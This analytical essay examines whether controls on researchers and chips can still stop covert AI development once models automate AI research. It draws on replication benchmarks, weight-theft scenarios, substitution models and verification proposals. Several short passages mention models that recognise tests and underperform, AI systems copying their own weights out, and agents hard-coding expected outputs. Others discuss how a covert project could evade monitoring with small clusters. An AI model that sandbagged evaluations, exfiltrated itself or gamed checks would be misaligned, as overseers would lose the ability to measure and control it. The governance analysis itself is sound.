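Agents put more of that know-how into writing. An agent works by producing text and running commands, and software can save all of it, including the failed attempts that a paper would leave out. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) says that a paper "lossily compresses" the research behind it. An agent's log loses much less of that research. Anthropic's study of wrong turns in research depended on such logs, which let other models resume an old session partway through. People who delegate work to agents must also spell out things they would once have left to a colleague's common sense, which turns some of their relational knowledge into text.

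A new agent can use these records immediately. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) points out that new copies of a model can start with the same weights and context as existing ones, and share code and experiment logs, without years of education or onboarding. In a human team, somebody who joins late has to learn from people who were there. A log doesn't record why the model preferred one idea to another, but another copy of the same model would tend to have the same preferences and wouldn't need the explanation.

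Those preferences are in the weights, and training can improve them. Falck and colleagues gave an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters machine-learning papers, each with one results figure removed. For each paper, the model had one hour on a seventh of an H200 chip to run an experiment that would recreate the figure. An AI judge scored the attempt, partly on whether the experiment tested the paper's claim, and training reinforced the steps that earned good scores. This is a little like an apprenticeship, since the model learns from judgements of its work without receiving a full set of rules.

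The resulting model, Faraday, uses OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5 as a tool for writing code. On test papers from other sciences, it did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60 percent of tasks, with average scores 6 and 8 percent higher. Falck and colleagues report that Faraday was more likely to build the mechanism a paper describes and less likely to hard-code the expected output.

The gain is modest, the judge was an AI model, and Faraday still needs a strong coding model to work with. But whatever research skill the training added is now stored in a file of weights, which would take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and fit in the memory of a single H100.

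Chuma and colleagues make a similar point about systems such as AlphaProof, in which a neural network proposes steps in a mathematical proof and a separate program checks them. The checker confirms that the proof is valid, but the knowledge of which step to try next is in the network's weights, where nobody can read it. That knowledge is still tacit, but anyone with access to the weights can copy them in hours, whereas Polanyi's apprentice needed years with a master.

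### Can a model rediscover a secret?

If a capable model can work out a laboratory's methods for itself, without a leak, secrecy protects those methods only for as long as that takes. Nobody has published a test of this on real trade secrets, but similar tests have used scientific papers. These tests differ from one another mainly in how much of the answer the agents receive.

CORE-Bench gives agents the most help, because it supplies a paper's code and data. The agents have to get the code running and reproduce the results. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, the best score on CORE-Bench's hardest tasks rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 78 percent with a model from late 2025, after which the maintainers declared the benchmark solved. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) corrected faulty tasks and removed shortcuts,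 and the best agent then scored 100 percent. The top scores held up in fields that the original test had not covered. So stolen code is now more useful to a thief, who no longer needs help from the people who wrote it.

Agents do much worse when they have to write the code themselves. In RECLAIM, the best agent reproduced 41 percent of papers released with code, data and weights. The best result was 27 percent without the weights and 15 percent without the code. Failed attempts used only 29 percent of their computing budget on average, so more chips would not have helped most of them. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

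Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money, so 15 percent is well below what the best models could do. Each agent had only one attempt per paper, and the exercise cost just $66 per successful reproduction. A determined project could afford many attempts, but it would then have to recognise which was right. One agent claimed 43 successes, but the auditor, who could see the correct answers, confirmed only 10.

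Results with stronger models vary widely. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* summarises a study in which a coding agent matched all 158 numerical targets in twelve runs on only four papers. In a public challenge that Abid describes in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, people working with coding agents examined 2,226 papers from the 2026 conference. They fully reproduced 266, or 12 percent, and confirmed at least one claim in 51 percent. Missing materials and the small scale of many tests lowered these figures. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which covers chemistry, photonics, robotics and other fields, GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced 14 percent of 93 papers but earned 59 percent of the available marks on average. Agents can usually reproduce a good part of a paper, but reproducing all of it is much harder.

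In all of these tests, the agents have the paper, its code or both, but a rival who wants a secret has neither. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) came closer to the rival's situation. For each of three recent machine-learning papers, agents received only the research question and the experimental setup, and they had no internet access. Six agents, running on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, chose their own directions and read one another's reports. A supervising agent kept them from dropping difficult questions too early. On average, the agents recovered 62.7 percent of the papers' findings.

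Some of those findings may have been in the models' training data, but memory can't explain most of the result, because other systems built on the same models recovered only 14 to 21 percent. The comparison also shows that much of the ability came from how Du and Chung organised the agents, and they have published the code for that.

The agents usually found the initial results but missed the deeper explanations that built on them. They did worst, at 41.9 percent, on the one paper that required them to train their own networks instead of studying one that was already trained. A frontier laboratory's secrets are mostly about training, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how well agents could rediscover them.

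Agents did less well in a stricter test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent the questions behind two unpublished papers, six days for each, and thousands of dollars of computing. The unpublished papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The agent did all the engineering without help, but these reviewers clearly rejected both of its papers. It had given up its most ambitious goals within ten hours, and it responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing its approach. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and the test covered only two cases. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* adds that another system using the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced papers that human reviewers rated on a par with accepted ones.

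These tests may be harder than the problems a covert project would face. Du and Chung scored agents on whether they found the same things as the original researchers, but a project that wants cheaper training can use any method that works. It can also measure how well a model performs for a given amount of compute, and agents do best on problems with a clear score like that.

How easily agents can rediscover a secret then depends on whether it is a new idea or a good combination of known ones. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 agent solutions to AI research tasks of this kind. The largest group, 44 percent, combined established techniques, and only three solutions were really new. Agents are therefore likely to rediscover a secret that consists of many small, familiar improvements, and much less likely to rediscover something like the transformer. If Anthropic is right that most progress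 is incremental, most secrets consist of such small improvements.

Partial leaks make rediscovery much easier. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, trained three small models to forget 20 classic algorithms, one at a time, and then gave them problems that needed the missing algorithm. Without hints, all three models failed to reinvent 9 of the 20 in every attempt. A general hint about the approach helped a little. With a step-by-step description in plain language, two of the three models recovered all 20 at least some of the time. One of those two never found Strassen's method for multiplying matrices without hints or with only the general one, but succeeded in 88 percent of attempts once it had the steps.

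The models had at most 12 billion parameters, so frontier models would presumably need less help. Even so, the experiment suggests that a rumour about what a laboratory is working on is far less useful than a paragraph explaining how the laboratory did it. One person can remember that explanation and leave with it, so secrecy duties still protect something after agents have taken over the coding.

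### Staff who leave and weights that leak

Know-how has often left AI companies with their staff, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Trammell notes that AI models presumably won't leave to start competitors, and that some models of economic growth imply this would speed up technological progress considerably. An approved project would also be easier to keep secret, because if agents do the work that once took hundreds of engineers, fewer people learn enough to be worth hiring away.

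A researcher who leaves a laboratory takes only part of what it knows, and needs colleagues, chips and time to use it. Someone who steals a model's weights gets everything the model can do, and can run as many copies as the available chips allow. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a ten-trillion-parameter model would take up ten terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. An employment register that records when senior researchers leave would not detect someone copying that file.

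The weights do not include the training data, the code or the logs, so a thief could use the model without knowing how to build the next one. This was a serious limitation with earlier models. A research-capable model can work on the missing parts itself, with about the same strengths and weaknesses as the agents in the rediscovery tests, and it also works well for training smaller models. A thief who took the logs along with the weights would have most of what was still missing.

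In an open race, stolen weights lose their value quickly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that cheaper open-weight models have matched expensive closed ones after a delay of often less than a year. A thief therefore gains a head start of some months, after which anyone can download something similar. But if a halt successfully stopped everyone from building better models, a copy of the best model stolen on the day the halt began could still be at the frontier ten years later.

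## What would a secret project still need once research is automated?

A covert project with a stolen model capable of AI research would already have much of the expertise it once had to recruit. This is why some argue that controls on researchers are becoming obsolete. Barnett warns that restrictions on people would become "far less effective". Scher had already made the argument more starkly in June 2026, writing that most AI research takes both human experts and compute until AI can do the research itself, after which "only compute is needed".

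Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Controls on researchers work because frontier research depends on a few thousand people, whom a regime can identify and watch.
2. A research-capable model can do those people's work.
3. A covert project can get hold of such a model and the chips to run it.
4. Those chips are also enough for the experiments that the research requires.

If all four hold, a project could advance the frontier without employing anyone the controls cover. Supporters of the controls already accept that frontier research depends on a small group, since the controls rely on that being true. Whether a covert project could get a model depends mostly on how well a regime secures and monitors models, but also on timing. Scher's remark is about a world where AI becomes good enough at research before an agreement starts. If the halt comes first, a covert project would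 need human researchers to build the research-capable model itself, and controls on them would still work as intended.

The other two premises depend on how much human work is left and how much compute the experiments take.

### How many people would a project still need?

Suppose a project used to need 1,000 researchers, and AI now does all but a share *s* of the work. If the remaining work takes people as long as it did before, the project needs about 1,000 × *s* researchers. That is 100 people if a tenth of the work remains, and 10 if a hundredth does. A smaller project, such as Kimi K2 with its 168 contributors, would need about 17 people if a tenth remains, and 2 if a hundredth does.

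This rule assumes that no amount of extra AI work can make up for missing human work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, has a more general version. If AI labour is unlimited on the tasks AI can do, then *L* people can produce at most

*L* × *s*^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, a number from 0 up to 1. At σ = 0, every task is indispensable in a fixed proportion. At higher values, doing more of one task partly makes up for doing less of another, as when a project runs ten times as many experiments because nobody is good at choosing between them. To match 1,000 unaided researchers, a project then needs 1,000 × *s*^(1/(1 − σ)) people.

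| Share of work that needs people | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 people | 250 | 169 |
| 25% | 250 | 63 | 29 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 3 |
| 1% | 10 | Less than one full-time person | Less than one full-time person |

Tadepalli takes a central value of 0.61 from an economic model of automation but considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible. The simple rule is therefore the most favourable case for a regime that relies on watching people. With even moderate substitution, a project could need only a handful of staff while a tenth of the work still required a person.

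These numbers are lower limits because they assume unlimited AI labour, but chips limit how much a project can run. With σ = 0.5 and 10 percent of the work left to people, a project with only enough chips for AI labour equal to 1,000 researchers would need 53 people in the same model, instead of 10. Because a project short of chips needs more staff, chip controls make researcher controls more useful, even without considering experiments.

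Outsiders can't observe *s*. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has taken over each one, but has published only the totals. He estimates *s* indirectly, starting from the length of task that models can complete, which doubles roughly every four months. He uses the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite to calculate that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people.

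At that rate, the human share would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent in about eleven months. Other plausible distributions of task lengths give estimates from eight months to more than two years. Some of the trend comes from growth in training compute, which a halt would stop. If only the part due to better methods continued, the same fall would take about two years.

This calculation's weak point is its assumption that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it. Deciding which of two projects to fund may take an experienced researcher ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of coding. If the remaining human work consists of decisions like that, it will shrink more slowly than the trend implies, and in Tadepalli's model it never reaches zero.

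### What would inspectors no longer see?

A secret project with 1,000 researchers would have to hire about a fifth of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies, which would be very hard to do unnoticed. A project with 100 researchers would need 2 percent of that group, and one with ten would need 0.2 percent. Ten departures would be easy to miss among people who retire, change careers or take a year off.

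Defectors would also be rarer. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best ways to find covert projects, and both depend on how many people know the secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has an independent 1 percent chance of informing the authorities in any year. With 1,000 members, somebody will almost certainly do so that year. With 100 members the chance is 63 percent, and with 10 it is about 10 percent. The real chance for a small team is probably lower still, since its leaders can be choosier about whom they trust.

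Several other methods Scher lists lose value for the same reason. Investigators can look through financial records for signs of hiring, or pose as recruiters to catch researchers willing to break the law, but a project that doesn't need to hire gives them little to find.

But head counts can mislead, because it also matters who the remaining ten people are. If people are still needed to choose research directions and judge results, the project has to find people who are unusually good at that. If David Luan is right that fewer than 150 people could lead such work, ten of them are much harder to lose track of than ten out of 5,000. A regime could then watch that small group more closely than it could watch thousands of researchers.

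If even one task strictly requires a person with rare skills, the project cannot continue without that person, however much AI labour it has. Controls on people would then still be useful, and arguably more effective, because there would be fewer people to watch.

Controls on human AI researchers won't stop a secret project if it needs people only for ordinary tasks. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a set of interviews about a company whose research AI has fully automated, lists maintaining physical infrastructure and meeting outside partners among the jobs that might still need people. Somebody also has to replace failed hardware and pay the electricity bill. Millions of people can do those jobs, and no register of AI researchers would include them. So which tasks resist automation matters more than how many do. Current evidence suggests that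 research judgement is the most likely to resist, which would help the controls remain effective, but AI companies are working hard to automate it.

### Can more labour make up for fewer chips?

Even a project that needs no human researchers would still need chips to run the AI researchers and the experiments they design. Barnett warns that models capable of automating AI research could drive rapid progress "through inference alone", which would make the experiments unimportant. Whether that is right depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

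Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function. If *C* is compute for experiments and *L* is research labour, human or AI, and the two have equal weight, then

research output = [½ *C*^((ε − 1)/ε) + ½ *L*^((ε − 1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε − 1))

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which is different from Tadepalli's σ between tasks. At ε = 0.5 the formula simplifies to 2/(1/*C* + 1/*L*). If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. If labour then grows without limit while compute stays at 1, output approaches 2, so adding labour can at most double it. At ε = 1 the formula becomes √(*C* × *L*), and 100 times the labour gives 10 times the output.

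| ε | 100 times the labour, same compute | Unlimited labour, same compute | 100 times the labour, a hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit | 1 |
| 2 | 30 | No limit | 26 |

The last column most closely resembles a covert project's position, since such a project might have plenty of AI labour but few chips. If progress is proportional to research output, then at ε = 0.5 the project would need 50 years to match one year of a frontier company's progress. At ε = 1 it would need one year, and at ε = 2 about two weeks. A regime designed to last decades would therefore be fairly safe at ε = 0.5 but would fail almost immediately at ε = 2.

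The limit also depends on the weights. If compute had a weight of one tenth instead of a half, the limit at ε = 0.5 would be 10 times the original output, which is too high to be much of a bottleneck in practice.

### What the spending of AI companies reveals

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs. If compute becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to researchers and companies raise compute per researcher by more than 10 percent, compute is replacing labour and the elasticity is above 1. If they raise it by less than 10 percent, the elasticity is below 1.

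Two estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, both from the same 27 company-years of data, differ widely. Measuring compute in raw operations gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes. Measuring it in experiments close to the size of a frontier training run gives −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero means that more labour is useless without more experiments.

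The estimates differ because the price of an operation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Operations became far cheaper while wages rose, and companies shifted their spending towards compute, as one would expect if compute can substitute for researchers. But frontier models grew faster than chips got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose even faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that the experiments were essential.

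We can't tell from the data which of these readings is right. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and the lower estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

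The ratio is also in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. The problem with the higher elasticity is that controlling for the size of frontier training runs changed the answer completely, when it should have made little difference if raw compute were the right measure. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

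The lower estimate is less reassuring about a covert project than it seems, because it calculates the number of near-frontier experiments as research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. A project with a thousandth of the chips that also plans a training run a thousandth of the size can run just as many experiments near its own frontier. Taken literally, the formula implies that a chip shortage limits how large a model the project can build, but not how fast its methods improve at that size. Whether this matters depends on how much methods can improve in small models and whether a small model can be dangerous.

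### How small can useful experiments be?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements in pre-training methods that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used, and estimated the compute behind the papers that introduced them. About half of the improvements needed fewer than 8 H100s. A cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2 (2019) would also have allowed about half.

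The original transformer paper is on the list. Its experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could repeat them all in about 40 minutes at full speed. A quarter of the improvements needed almost no computation in total, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. But some of these needed many chips at once. Testing ZeRO, a method for spreading a training run over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

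These figures leave out much of the cost. The papers report the experiments that worked and usually omit earlier failures. Many also omit the later, larger tests that convinced developers to risk a method on an expensive training run. The catalogue excludes the secret methods of closed companies and everything after pre-training.

The hardware used to develop a typical innovation has roughly doubled each year, and if that continues, the median innovation will use about 1,000 H100s by 2028. This growth would make chip controls considerably more effective, but it may reflect the hardware researchers had more than what they needed. Barnett expects that under a hardware cap, researchers would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, and look for methods suited to small systems.

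Gundlach and colleagues give the best reason to think that a small project would miss something important. They found that the gain from transformers grows with the size of the training run. The older design, the LSTM, needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets puts the figure in the hundreds. Transformers took little compute to test, but most of their benefit came from large training runs that a covert project couldn't carry out.

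A shortage of compute can also hide good ideas. A method might make small models worse but large models better, and researchers who could train only small ones would discard it. The opposite mistake is also common, and Scher cites practitioners who report that many ideas do well in small experiments and then fail in larger ones. Automated researchers with few chips would have both problems, and thinking harder would only partly help, since nobody has a reliable theory of which methods keep working as models grow.

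Cunningham and colleagues raise another possibility, that developers found methods that work best in large models because they expected to build large models and had little reason to look for others. If so, the historical record underestimates what a determined search for small-scale methods would find. Nobody has tried such a search with thousands of AI researchers, so progress in small models could have been slow because of how AI works or just because few people looked for methods that suit them.

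### What abundant AI labour might achieve

For the Forethought interviews in March 2024, interviewers asked five people who had worked at leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that thought 30 times as fast, while compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. This would provide 900 times as much labour. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one pointed out that there was already a queue for compute. Even so, their guesses for overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times the normal pace.

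In the equal-weights formula, a twofold gain from 900 times the labour corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, and a twentyfold gain to about 0.93. The interviewees' guesses therefore imply that compute is a real bottleneck, but they cover nearly the whole range from a tight limit to a loose one. They are also weak evidence for any particular number, because they come from only five people, all of whom the interviewers already knew.

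The interviewees expected the largest gains in small experiments, where writing the code takes more time than running it. Refining a trained model and building software around one also use little compute. But one interviewee doubted that small experiments could replace large ones. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a technique behind most chatbots, works on GPT-3 but may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2. Researchers limited to models that small might never have discovered the technique's value.

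*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 essay, makes the best case that labour matters more than this. It compares three imaginary companies, each with 10 million H100-years of compute.

| | Time | Researchers | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | Median at a frontier company |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | Typical of a frontier company that has grown fast |
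| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | As good as the world's best 100 |

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp, because 800 average researchers can't make good use of that much compute in a week. The essay puts the gap at tenfold or more. If so, AutomatedCorp should outperform NormalCorp by a similar factor, unless today's companies are at exactly the point where extra labour stops helping. The essay's best guess is a factor of 20.

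The argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks compute is a hard limit, but it doesn't settle the question. Companies choose how many researchers to hire and how many chips to buy, so they may already be near a balance where losing most of one input would do great harm and adding more of it would help little. A farm with a sensible balance of land and water, for example, would lose most of its crop if it lost most of its water, but would gain little from a flood. The essay replies to this objection that compute for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without becoming useless for lack of people. A commenter answers that researchers ran ever larger experiments over that period, so the number of near-frontier experiments grew much less.

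According to the author's reply to the commenter, a company with abundant AI labour could aim for a training run about a thousandth of the size it could otherwise attempt, and run many experiments close to that size. It would give up roughly four years of progress in exchange for much faster improvement afterwards. A covert project would have to take this approach anyway.

But AutomatedCorp has 200,000 H100s, more than 10,000 times the MIRI draft's limit of 16 for an unmonitored cluster. The essay assumes that a future AI researcher working at human speed would need about a fifth of an H100. If that guess is right, 16 H100s could run 80 researchers with no experiments, or 40 researchers with 8 chips left for experiments. Forty tireless experts would be a serious team, but far short of the unlimited labour in the formulas.

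### How well do agents use the compute they have?

Tests of current agents suggest that experiments cost much more than the thinking behind them. *ComputeWise* (2026) replays recorded training runs on a simulated chip to measure how long an agent takes to reach a known answer. The text that agents generate costs almost nothing compared with the chip time for their experiments. Without help, eight leading models spent 52 percent of their chip time on work the answer needed. Eliminating all the waste would give them nearly twice as much from the same hardware, a useful gain, but not enough to overcome a hundredfold shortage.

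Extra chips don't help an agent that plans badly. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a coding agent repeated its projects on eight H100s instead of weaker chips, and the average score an AI reviewer gave its papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. *MLS-Bench* (2026) let agents decide how to divide a limited budget among experiments of different sizes, and most did worse than without that choice. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse despite using much more.

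Both results date from May, and the newest models choose experiments better. Claude Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.3 over the best experts in TasteVal, so good judgement can already replace some extra hardware. But Jaffe and Sherburn measured this with one experiment running at a time. A multiplier of 2 means getting the same result in half the time on one chip, and they warn that it doesn't mean getting the same result with half the chips. A long series of experiments allows more rounds of learning than a large batch run at once, so a project with few chips but plenty of time is at less of a disadvantage than you would expect from its chip count.

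*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) shows how little hardware such a project can use. An agent worked on neural network design for about ten weeks, submitting around 150 jobs and using roughly 2,400 chip-hours, the equivalent of keeping one and a half chips busy throughout. Months of automated research can therefore fit well below any limit a regime could realistically enforce, although this work was far from the frontier and does not establish whether the results would hold in a large model.

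### Would progress feed on itself?

A covert project has a roughly fixed stock of chips. The danger is greatest if better methods produce better AI researchers, which then find further improvements fast enough for progress to accelerate without new hardware. Two recent papers estimate whether this would happen.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on Epoch AI's composite index, where Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent a point by spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Staff probably overestimated their gain, so the true figure for that period is likely to be lower. But the gain per point also seems to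 be rising, because recent models help researchers much more than early ones did.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports a more even split, with progress accelerating in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations when compute and the number of people are fixed. He cautions that this is not a probability, since it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs. In most of the simulations, the main limit is how fast AI labour becomes cheaper to run, and in a minority it is the tasks AI still can't do. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't test the bottleneck that the Forethought interviewees thought most important. If that bottleneck is real, acceleration is less likely than the simulations suggest.

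Trammell argues that even with plenty of chips, a project can productively use only so many AI researchers at once, and further copies add little. Experiments have steps that must happen in order, and a training run can't use the result of a calculation before the calculation finishes. The researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. Copies of one model share the same biases, which lowers the number a project can use. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr.

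This affects a large approved project more than a covert one, since a team of 40 or 80 copies is unlikely to reach the maximum. The order of the steps affects both. If a training run takes three months on the available chips, adding researchers won't shorten it unless they find a better method.

### When can chip controls replace controls on people?

After automation, a regime's ability to control secret projects depends heavily on how tightly compute limits research. If the limit is tight, chip controls can replace much of what researcher controls used to do. A project with any number of AI experts could still make no progress without a large cluster, and Scher notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Losing track of researchers would then be a setback that the regime could survive.

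If the limit is loose, controls on researchers and on chips both weaken. AI labour replaces the people whom inspectors know how to find, and it also makes up for the chips that the regime restricts. Before automation, inspectors who couldn't find the hardware could still watch the people, but neither is easy to find once AI does the research.

Limited compute would probably constrain some kinds of research much more than others. Testing a new idea in a small model, refining an existing model and writing better software around it all take modest amounts of compute. Confirming that a method works at the frontier and training the model that uses it both take a great deal. Chip controls should therefore be reasonably good at preventing a covert project from building something more capable than any existing system, but they are much worse at preventing it from finding ways to reach existing capabilities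 with less compute.

Methods that need less compute weaken a cap on compute, and controls on researchers were supposed to slow the development of those methods. Automation weakens these controls most in the kind of research where chip controls are least able to replace them.

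## Can capable models be controlled instead?

If AI systems take over the work of AI researchers, a regime could control the systems instead of the people. It could stop developers from training research-capable models, secure the weights of existing ones, allow chips to run only approved models, screen what those models do, and check new training runs for forbidden methods. Scher's catalogue of ways to verify a research ban covers all five.

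| Control | What it checks | What it needs | How ready it is | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training of research-capable models | Training data and test scores | Access to every large training run | Tests exist, but none can rule an ability out | A model may be able to do more than its scores show |
| Secure weights | Who can copy the file | Defences against states, insiders and AI systems | Years of work remain | One stolen copy is enough |
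| Approved models only | Which model a chip is running | Chips that can prove what they run | Strong versions are perhaps two to five years away | Chips nobody has registered |
| Screened inference | Prompts, tool use and outputs | Screening on nearly every cluster | Companies already screen for other misuse | Disguised work and unregistered chips |
| Reviewed training runs | Code, data and methods | Inspectors and a list of permitted techniques | Automated code review is common, but proving it complete is hard | Training on hidden chips |

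### Why training is easier to control than use

Training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, by Barnett's estimate, and running it takes only a few. Barnett also puts the weights of the leading open-weight models at about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 can hold a model that size. A one-gigabit internet connection can transmit a copy in a little over two hours.

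The MIRI draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s together have 1.28 terabytes of memory, just enough to run a leading open-weight model.

Scher and colleagues chose this limit with training in mind. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, which makes forbidden training impractical. But the limit does little to stop anyone from running a finished model. The draft lets people keep using existing models because it is meant to take effect before any model can automate AI research.

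Larger models would need more hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Stored at half a byte per parameter, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, slightly more than 16 H100s can hold. But the draft's limit is based on processing speed, not memory. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 and has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of those could easily hold Kimi K3. Barnett suggests a separate cap on memory as a defence against training spread over many small sites. That cap would also make it harder to run large models unmonitored.

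Running a model with ten trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 125 H100s. The draft forbids an unmonitored cluster of that size, but inspectors would still have to find it. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. So a regime can probably find the hardware used to train frontier models, but may well miss a cluster just large enough to run one.

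### Stopping developers from training research-capable models

Preventing a dangerous model from being built is more reliable than controlling it afterward. As an example, Scher suggests a rule that would limit code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Inspectors would identify the data the developer had used and separate the code from the rest. They would also give the model extra training and better tools during the tests, to bring out abilities that a simple exam would miss.

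Inspectors can't yet reliably check which data went into a model. Researchers have proposed ways for a developer to prove this, but Scher says these need more work before a regime could use them. Even a perfectly enforced cap would allow a lot of code. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and 5 percent of that is about 740 billion. Programming is also one of the main legal uses of AI, so a cap low enough to matter would be expensive.

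A more basic problem is that the tests can prove that a model is able to do something, but not that it is unable to. After a low score, somebody else may still get the model to succeed with better instructions, different tools or a little more training, so nobody can currently put an upper bound on what a model can do. Newer models are also better at recognising when someone is testing them, and a model that behaves differently during tests may score below its real ability.

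Running a model for longer can also make up for less training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model has to answer at the first attempt, but might take only 10^24 FLOP if it can reason at length or try many times. The figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a model trained within the MIRI draft's limit could match one trained with a hundred times as much computation.

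Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they limit training FLOP because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. That uncertainty is a reason to set the limit low, with a margin for abilities that tests would miss. But any training limit comes too late for models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the draft's threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

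### Keeping weights secure

Once a research-capable model exists, a regime has to keep others from copying it. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn that thieves could use stolen AI software to build stronger systems without first recruiting talented researchers. They are most worried about AI agents that could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, perhaps within a year, with little compute and help from only a few people with generic technical skills. A list of AI researchers would probably not include those people.

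Clymer and colleagues want developers to have defences against insiders, highly resourced attackers and the AI systems themselves, which might copy their own weights to outside computers. They expected these defences to take years of concerted effort and to go far beyond what leading laboratories were doing in April 2025. Scher, writing more than a year later, still thought company security was unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state.

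Attackers have also gained better tools. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Defenders can use such models too, but they have to protect every copy of the weights, and a company that sells access to a model keeps copies on every cluster that serves its customers.

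### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

A state that had trained a dangerous model might offer to delete it to reassure its rivals. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Inspectors can watch someone erase a file without learning whether another copy exists.

Arms inspectors have an easier job with physical objects than with model weights, which have no serial numbers and can be copied exactly. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. A factory is in one place and would be hard to rebuild secretly. The MIRI draft treats AI chips in a similar way, with a register of serial numbers and a certificate for each chip a state destroys.

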